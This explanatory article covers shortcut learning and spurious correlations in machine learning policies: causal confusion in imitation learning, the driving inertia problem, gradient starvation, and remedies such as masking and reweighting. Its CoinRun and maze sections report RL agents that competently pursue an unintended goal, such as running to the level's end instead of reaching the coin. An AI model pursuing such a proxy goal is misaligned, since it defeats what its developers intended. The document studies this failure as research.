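# Withholding shortcut features in training so that policies do not rely on spurious correlations

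## What is a shortcut feature, and what does it mean to withhold one?

A shortcut feature is a property of a machine learning system's input that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A system that relies on such a feature does well on examples that resemble its training data but fails when the feature no longer predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Withholding a shortcut feature means changing the training so that the feature is unavailable to the system or carries no useful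 information.

Researchers have many names for this problem. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) bring several of them under one definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. One is "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the faces of the people who questioned it. Much of the theory was developed around image classifiers, but the same failure occurs in systems that act, such as driving software, robots and chatbots.

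### How a policy learns

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A driving policy maps camera images to steering and braking. A language model is also a policy, since it maps a prompt to a response. A feature is any property of the observation that the rule could use, such as a pedestrian in the road, the angle of the camera, or the length of a candidate answer.

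Many driving and robot policies learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations. The policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. For each observation, it predicts an action, and a loss function measures how far that action is from the expert's. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

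This loss is usually an average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the parameters θ that minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ is the loss on one example, xᵢ the observation, yᵢ the right answer and n the number of training examples. The formula does not specify which features the policy should use. Mistakes on a rare kind of example also add very little to the average, because few terms of the sum come from such examples.

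Ordinary testing does not reveal shortcuts. Developers usually set aside a random part of the data for testing, so the test examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data and contain the same coincidences in the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that pass in-distribution tests but fail out-of-distribution ones, whose examples come from a different distribution. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always appear in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all sort these pictures correctly, so no in-distribution test can distinguish the three rules. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

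### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, offer an illustration from driving. A network learns to drive by behavioural cloning from images that take in both the windscreen and the dashboard. On the dashboard is a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network reaches a low training loss by braking only when the light is on. On the road this is useless, because the light is an effect of braking and stays dark until something else applies the brake.

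Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recording has 1,000 frames, each paired with the action the driver takes next, and that the right action is to brake exactly when there is an obstacle ahead. In most frames the driver keeps doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so the light agrees with the right action. They disagree in ten frames where an obstacle has appeared but the driver has not yet pressed the brake, and in ten where the road has cleared but the driver has not yet released it.

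| Group | Frames | Right action | Action under the rule "brake when the light is on" | Accuracy of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, light on | 190 | brake | brake | 100% |
| Obstacle, light off | 10 | brake | drive on | 0% |
| No obstacle, light on | 10 | drive on | brake | 0% |
| No obstacle, light off | 790 | drive on | drive on | 100% |

Each row is a group, meaning all the examples with the same right action and the same shortcut value. The obstacle is the core feature because it determines which action is right, both in the recording and afterwards. The light is the shortcut feature, and its correlation with the right action is spurious. A rule that uses only the light is right in 980 of 1,000 frames (98%), but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

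A perfect obstacle detector would score 100%, but obstacles are harder to recognise in an image than a lit lamp. A detector that erred on 3% of frames would drive far better than the light-only rule but have a lower average score. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, write the same comparison as an inequality for policies that can copy the expert's previous action. Copying has the lower training loss whenever the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unpredictably is smaller than the best driving policy's error on the recordings.

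The same pattern appears in real datasets. For the Waterbirds benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, usually matching the background to the type of bird. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. An image classifier trained to minimize average loss reached 97.3% accuracy on new images overall, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. It was almost perfect on the training images for every combination, including the rare ones, so the failure did not show up in its training accuracy.

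A crossed test shows the difference directly by pairing core and shortcut features in combinations that are absent or nearly absent from training. In the brake light example, the nearly absent combinations are obstacles with the light off and clear roads with the light on. The shortcut rate is the share of episodes (runs of the policy) in such a test in which the policy takes the action that the shortcut feature indicates. For the light-only rule, it is 100%. An unskilled policy can have both a low shortcut rate and a low success rate, since it may take neither the action the cue indicates nor the one the task requires.

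### The general setting

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, write the observation as a pair X = (U, Z), where U is the information the task requires and Z is an irrelevant cue. In the driving example, U is whether there is an obstacle and Z is whether the light is on. The right action A depends only on U, so p(A | U, Z) = p(A | U), and the intended policy ignores Z.

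Shortcuts become possible when U and Z are dependent in the training data, which Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) write as p_train(U, Z) ≠ p_train(U) p_train(Z) in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Because U determines the action, Z then predicts it too. The policy receives a single image, with no indication of which part is U and which is Z.

Mutual information measures the strength of the dependence as the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the table above, uncertainty about the obstacle is 0.72 bits, and knowing the state of the light removes 0.59 of them. On the normalised scale that Xing and colleagues use, where 0 is independence and 1 is complete dependence, the brake light scores 0.81.

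A vision-language-action model is a robot policy, built on a pretrained model of images and text, that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Gerigk and colleagues call the instructed task T. The intended policy bases its actions on U and T, while a shortcut policy uses the cue Z in place of T. Xing and colleagues produced a shortcut policy on a real robot by further training π0, a vision-language-action model, on recordings that paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they then gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

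The dependence can come from the world or from how people gathered the data, a distinction Steinmann and colleagues draw. The link between viewpoint and instruction came from data collection, and a more varied set of recordings would not contain it. The link between the brake light and braking comes from the world. Any faithful recording of a human driver will show it, and a thousand more hours of such driving would leave the proportions in the table roughly unchanged.

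### Relative to a task and a setting

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the system's task. If the task were to label old recordings by whether the driver was braking, the light would be the core feature. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about bird photographs, where the background is a spurious cue to the species but a relevant one to the habitat. Where the system is used also matters. Software that only predicted the driver's next action in recordings of human driving could keep using the light and stay 98% accurate, but the correlation breaks when the policy controls the pedals itself.

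Statistics defines a spurious correlation more strictly, as one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine learning papers apply this definition. Researchers instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it and whether it does social harm. Bell and Wang also show why the causal test alone would be too strict. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so one is a useful predictor of the other even though neither causes the other.

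So someone has to decide which features are core before withholding the rest, and this is not always easy, because the same pixels can contain both a core feature and a shortcut. A driving policy, for example, needs several past frames to work out how fast other cars are moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that those frames also reveal what the driver was doing a moment ago, and a policy can score well by taking the shortcut of repeating it.

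### Five places to withhold a cue

Developers can withhold a cue during training in five ways: by keeping it out of the data, out of the input all of the time, out of the input some of the time, out of the network's internal representation, or out of the comparison or reward that the policy learns from.

The usual way to withhold a shortcut in the data is reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence, or samples them more often, so that the shortcut becomes less predictive. Giving each of the four groups in the table a total weight of 250, which counts every rare frame 25 times, would cut the light-only rule's accuracy from 98% to 50%. Reweighting requires some rare frames to exist. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) build that requirement into their definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where a cue is spurious only if it occurs with more than one right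 answer. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can be spurious even when the correlation is perfect. If a recording had no rare frames, the developer would have to collect or construct them.

Withholding a feature from the whole input means masking it, by deleting or overwriting it. For example, a black rectangle over the dashboard in every frame, both during training and on the road, hides the dashboard light. In the illustration by de Haan and colleagues, only the network with the masked dashboard drives well.

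Periodic ablation masks the feature on only some training steps, either on a schedule or at random. If the dashboard were covered in a random half of the training frames, the policy would have to brake correctly without the light in those frames but could still use it in the others. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a driving policy, hides the car's past positions in 50% of training examples, because a network that always received them might stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. The masking can also depend on the robot's state. *AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) hides the view from a robot arm's wrist camera while the gripper is closed around an object, and leaves it visible while the arm reaches and grasps, when the arm needs the close-up detail.

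A developer can instead leave the light in every image and train the network so that its internal activations carry less information about it. This is commonly done with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the cue from the activations while the policy network is trained to make that prediction fail. In the driving example, the light and the right action agree in 980 frames out of 1,000, so removing all information about the light would also remove most of the information about the right action. Wen and colleagues faced this problem when the cue was the driver's previous action. They gave the second network the correct current action as an extra input, so that the policy network has to discard only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide. Gerigk and colleagues adapt the adversarial technique to robots that follow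 a visual cue instead of the instruction.

The comparison or reward matters for policies that learn from judgements of their output, as most chatbots do. For the brake light, an evaluator would compare pairs of drives that were identical except for the lamp and mark each pair as a tie, so that the lamp carried no information about which drive was better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose this for language models, adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in a cue such as length or agreement with the user's opinion. Human judges may well favour the longer response in such a pair, but Moya and colleagues still count length as spurious because they do not want it to determine what the policy does in use.

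## How do shortcuts mislead a policy that acts on the world?

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so one error can lead it into situations that were rare in its training data. This does not happen to an image classifier, which receives its next photograph from the same collection even after mislabeling one. A policy's actions can also change where the shortcut cue comes from.

### Feedback between actions and observations

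In the brake light example, the driver's braking turned on the light in the recording, but on the road the policy's own braking turns it on. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on would therefore never start braking by itself, and would never release the brake once something else had applied it.

A policy that relies only partly on the cue can fail in a similar way. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that approaches a yellow traffic light and receives its previous action as an input. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of the next input and makes further braking more likely. The policy's own actions therefore drive covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

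Spencer and colleagues restate a worst-case bound that Ross and colleagues proved in 2011. Suppose a cloned policy π disagrees with the expert π* on a fraction ε of the expert's observations, and each of the T steps in an episode costs between 0 and 1. Then J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost of an episode. The bound contains T² because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and that mistake can add cost at every remaining step, up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the extra cost would be about Tε, or 0.1.

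An algorithm called DAgger reduces the bound to the order of Tε, at least where the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. It lets the learner act, collects the expert's choices of action in the situations the learner reaches, and adds them to the training data. The expert must be available throughout training. Without one, low error on recordings can be a poor guide to performance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations that its training did not cover.

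### The founding study of causal confusion

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information could make a cloned policy worse. They used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must move forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. They then recorded the expert's behaviour.

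They then cloned each expert twice, using the same recordings and network design. One clone received the shortcut, the expert's previous action, with every observation. In MountainCar and Hopper this was an extra number among the inputs, and in the Atari games it was a digit printed over the picture. The other clone received random noise in place of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered picture in the Atari games.

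Both clones predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held out from training. When they performed the task, the clone that wasn't given the previous action approached the expert's reward as it trained on more recordings. The clone that was given the previous action needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had the lower error on held-out recordings but earned less reward.

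de Haan and colleagues called this failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion: the policy treats something that merely correlates with the expert's actions as a cause of them. They found the same symptom in driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. There, one policy saw where the car had recently been and the other did not.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
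|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without position history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely, but the policy with the better predictions drove worse on all three measures.

Statistics on the recordings alone could not identify the shortcut. In MountainCar, the two inputs that determined the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the previous action, which was the shortcut, shared 0.65. A standard test for causes measures how much information an input still gives about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits on this test because the simulator computes each state exactly from the one before, so the test would have ruled out all three as causes.

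### Choosing a mask by trial

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed relies on intervention, which means changing something and observing the result. In the driving example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. Their algorithm does something similar by hiding different parts of the observation from the policy:

1. Split the observation into n separate factors. The inputs of MountainCar and Hopper are already separate numbers. For the Atari games, a network compressed each picture into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown.
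2. Train one policy under random masks. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, in which each zero hides one factor. The policy receives the masked observation together with G itself, so it learns how to act with each set of visible factors.
3. Run the policy for an episode under one mask and record the total reward. Repeat this with other masks, and use linear regression to estimate how much each visible factor adds to the reward. Masks with a higher predicted reward get more of the later trials.
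4. Keep the mask with the highest predicted reward.

Thirty factors allow more than a billion possible masks, but the regression estimates only one weight per factor and a constant. In the driving example, showing the obstacle would raise the reward and showing the light would lower it, so the algorithm would keep the obstacle and hide the light.

A second version queries the expert instead of running trials. It collects situations in which the policy's choice depends most on the mask, gets the right action for each from the expert, and looks for the mask under which the policy's actions best match the expert's answers.

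With tens of episodes of trial runs, the algorithm found the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper and performed nearly as well as the clone that had never seen the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown it matched a clone that used the same compressed pictures without the printed digit, and in Enduro it improved on the confused clone. Asking the expert questions also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

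Training under random masks was not enough by itself. A policy trained this way that still saw every factor when it was used did better than the confused clone in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but not in Pong or Enduro. The factors also had to be separate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each contained some of the shortcut, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

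### The inertia problem in driving

The shortcut in these experiments was added artificially. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes one that arose naturally in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy received a camera image, a route instruction and the car's speed, which it needed to judge when to accelerate or brake. In the training recordings, a car stopped at a red light, for example, nearly always stays still in the next frame, so zero speed predicts no throttle. Once the policy stops the car, it observes zero speed and applies no throttle, so the car stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem.

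Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a programmed expert. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and the policies trained on only 10 hours did best in most conditions. They attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since additional hours mostly repeat the most common behaviour.

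To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual evidence about motion, such as free space ahead or a traffic light's state, and to rely less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start moving.

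A low rate of inertia failures can be misleading because a policy can achieve it by using the throttle more and hitting more cars. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds together a policy's rates of inertia failures and collisions. The paper's method compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help to predict the car's speed. It kept two variables, and reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods.

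### A dispute about the diagnosis

Spencer and colleagues argue that the clones failed because the data or the network was too limited, and that causality is the wrong explanation. A hidden common cause can make a correlation misleading however much data there is, but they found no hidden variables in the tasks that de Haan and colleagues used. Cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy. In their account, the errors left by these limits fell on a feature with strong feedback.

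They support this with results from seven standard control tasks, where plain cloning from 25 expert recordings per task usually scored within the expert's margin of error. In Hopper it scored 3,258, compared with the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported that cloning performed poorly, and got what they call reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of model.

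These results weaken the claim that cloning is bound to fail on such tasks, but they do not overturn the comparison between the two clones, which had the same data and network design and differed only in the extra input. The dispute mainly affects the choice of remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more data and a better network will solve the easy cases, and harder ones need a simulator or an expert to correct for the shift. The driving results show that the extra data must also be varied. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that the more variables a policy observes, the more thinly the recordings cover their combinations.

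Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would defeat cloning even with unlimited data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of airline tickets in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal events that the data omits. The recorded prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts do not know at the time. A policy cloned from these prices learns a biased rule, because past prices carry information about the costs. Shao and colleagues treat causal confusion as a special case of their framework.

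Practice in the environment can help in some of these cases. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Swamy and colleagues that a policy which learns from its own episodes can eventually match an expert who sees more than it does, whereas methods that use only fixed recordings rely on misleading features. De Haan and colleagues had seen a hint of this when adding the previous action as an input made no significant difference to an imitation method that practises in the environment. However, that method needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper to match what their own algorithm achieved in tens of episodes.

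The mask search has proved hard to scale. Samsami and colleagues object that its complexity grows exponentially with the number of factors. The regression avoids testing every mask, but a single network must still learn to act under all of them. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) represents camera images as 153,600 numbers, far too many for an exhaustive search. Its method chooses the mask as part of training the robot policy, and the paper reports better generalisation than the same kind of policy trained without this step.

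*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups the inertia problem, the copying of previous actions, and robots' reliance on camera viewpoint as related problems. So far, each has needed its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

### CoinRun

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts throughout training, so its data already include the consequences of its mistakes. It can still learn a shortcut if the cue and the reward always occur together in the training environment.

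*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Software generates the levels, so an agent can train on a very large number of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. This is a crossed test, in which the coin is the core feature and the end of the level is the shortcut. The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The reward was correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same amount.

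The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents reached the end without the coin much less often, and more random placement reduced these failures further.

An agent running to the right will touch some coins by accident, so counting coins can hide the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They suggest the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

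### How much variation is enough

Later work confirmed that varied training levels help but found that 2% is not a general threshold. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the upper right corner, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. When they then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

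In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the shortcut called for different behavior. In two of the games, agents followed the shortcut until these levels reached a share of about 10%. In the third, agents stopped following it at about 1%.

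They also proved that training may fail when the share of separating levels, α, is small. Suppose the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the shortcut can be optimal in all the other levels, in which case its average reward is at most α below the maximum. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the shortcut policy. They also observed this outcome in their experiments.

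Their remedy is to select training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy obtains. A policy that follows the shortcut has high regret in exactly the levels that separate the two goals, so it trains on those levels more often. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked at every non-zero share they tested. With estimated rewards, the method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

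### Wrong goals and missing skills

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing useful, for example because it dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and means some other reward function for which its actions would make sense.

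The CoinRun agents still got past enemies and obstacles on the way to the end of the level, which is evidence that their failure was not one of capability. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It was following a direction, even past the place where the coin used to be.

The experiment does not rule out that the agent may have been unable to recognise the coin as separate from the end of the level. A part of the network that estimated future reward gave high values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But agents of the same design learned to collect the coin when its position varied in training, so the network was able to learn the distinction, which the original levels did not require.

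The same pattern appeared in another game, where the cue was useful in its own right. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

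Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares how well an agent's path is explained by a model that pursues a goal and by one that follows a fixed table of reactions. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. For a path that wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. But these were scripted paths in a small grid. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun depends on the behavioural evidence.

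Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide broader evidence that such behaviour is orderly rather than incompetent wandering. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often.

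The agents' preferences depended on which features stood out. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Preferences also depended on the order of training. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

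## Why does gradient descent learn the shortcut first?

Gradient descent makes larger changes to parameters that have more effect on the loss, so features that are large in the input, simple to compute or present in most examples shape a policy's behaviour early in training. Once the policy predicts the training data well from those features, the loss and its gradient are small, so the policy learns little about the others. Both effects appear even in a model with only two weights.

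### A model with two features

Suppose the right action is y = +1 (brake) or y = −1 (drive on), and the policy observes two numbers. The core feature equals y and the shortcut feature equals 3y, so each predicts the right action perfectly in training. The policy multiplies the shortcut by a weight v and the core feature by a weight w, adds the results to get a score, and brakes if the score is positive.

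The margin m is the score multiplied by y. It is positive when the policy is right, and it grows as the policy becomes more confident. Here m = 3v + w in every example. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is a standard loss for choosing between two actions, and it treats p = 1/(1 + e^m) as the policy's probability of taking the wrong one. The slope of the loss is −3p with respect to v and −p with respect to w. Training then goes as follows:

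1. Both weights start at zero, so the margin is zero and p is 1/2.
2. Each step of gradient descent, with step size η, adds 3ηp to the shortcut weight and ηp to the core weight.
3. Both additions contain the same p, so the shortcut weight is always three times the core weight. If the core weight has reached a, the shortcut weight is 3a.
4. The margin is 3 × 3a + a = 10a. The shortcut supplies 9a of this, or 9/10.

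The shortcut's size affects the margin twice, because it makes the shortcut's weight grow three times as fast and then multiplies that weight. In general, a shortcut of size B would supply B²/(B² + 1) of the margin.

Suppose the correlation reverses after training, so that the shortcut equals −3y. The margin becomes −9a + a = −8a, which is −0.8 times the trained margin. A policy trained to a margin of 4 gives the right action a probability of 98% in training. After the reversal, its margin is −3.2 and it gives the wrong action a probability of 96%. The core feature still favors the right action, but its weight is too small to outweigh the shortcut. Training longer before the reversal would make the wrong action even more probable afterward, since the two weights grow in the same ratio.

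The core weight also grows more slowly than it would without the shortcut, because every update contains the factor p, which shrinks as the margin grows, and the shortcut makes the margin grow quickly. For very small steps, the margin m satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 10t, where t is the step size times the number of steps. For a policy that receives only the core feature, it satisfies m + e^m = 1 + t. The table compares the two policies after equal amounts of training.

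| Margin with both features | Probability of the wrong action | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Core weight after equal training without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.63 |

At first the shortcut makes little difference to the core weight. By the last row, the core weight is a quarter of what it would have been after the same training without the shortcut.

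### Gradient starvation

This slowdown is an instance of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Learning the frequent feature reduces the loss, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define when one feature starves another. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, meaning that making feature i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j, although feature j has not changed. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the same examples contain both. The proof covers a two-class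 task, the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. An online summary of *Gradient Starvation* gives an example in which the second feature's strength stays at 2 while the first feature's rises from 2 to 8. The network learns the first feature faster and stops learning the second.

Their main demonstration uses points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network learned an almost straight boundary that passed very close to the points, and it ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several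 standard methods for preventing overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can reach zero loss by following the arrows. The positions contain the information needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, it has almost no loss left to reduce. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because the network then fails to learn chess.

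Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the network's score, which discourages very confident predictions. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The network had still learned the colour cue, since it did as badly as the ordinary network on coloured images with the digits removed. But it was less confident on those images, so a digit's shape could outweigh its colour. These results are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose every method's training settings.

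Spectral decoupling would not help in the two-feature model. Every example there has the same margin, so the penalty would make the margin stop growing sooner, but the shortcut would still contribute 9/10 of it. The method needs training examples in which the features differ.

### Training data with exceptions

Most real datasets contain exceptions, in which the shortcut indicates the wrong answer. Let α be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the right answer, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the shortcut and core features. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove that if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, the network tends to be right on the examples that fit the correlation and wrong on the exceptions early in training.

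In the two-feature model, each feature's strength is the square of its size, which is 9 for the shortcut and 1 for the other feature. The condition becomes 9(2α − 1) > 1, so the shortcut leads whenever it agrees with the right action in more than about 56% of examples, far below the brake light's 98%.

Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order of learning in an image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they showed the classifier the bird and the background separately. Its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

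Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) describe the speeds more exactly in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error splits into independent parts. Each part shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where the eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the training data push the network in one direction. If the two features in the model above varied independently, their eigenvalues would be 9 and 1, and the error that the shortcut can remove would shrink nine times as fast as the error that the other feature can remove. Lim and colleagues show for linear networks that a feature shared by a large cluster of examples has a large eigenvalue. A shortcut can therefore be fast to learn because it is common, as well as because it is large.

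A policy that learns the shortcut first need not rely on it permanently. In the two-feature model, a policy gets the exceptions right only if its core weight is more than three times its shortcut weight. If the data contained some exceptions, gradient descent would eventually reach that point, because the exceptions would account for most of the remaining loss. But a real observation contains many other numbers, which the network can use to memorise the exceptions instead.

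*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a linear model that received 300 numbers. One was a core feature that always gave the right answer, one was a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with it in 90% of training examples, and the other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It classified about 90% of examples correctly where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The model had used the noise to memorise the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, which didn't help on new examples. The same memorisation can undermine reweighting, since examples that a network already fits contribute little loss even with extra weight.

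Puli and colleagues trace the result to a known property of gradient descent with logistic loss. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, and small weights on the noise can correct the few exceptions. Together, these weights can have a smaller norm than a solution that relies on the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that they do when exceptions are rare enough and the shortcut and the number of inputs are large enough.

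They therefore propose loss functions that rise again once a margin passes a chosen threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a model with exactly equal margins must rely on the core feature alone. On several image and language tasks, these losses matched or outperformed methods that use more compute to train two models in sequence.

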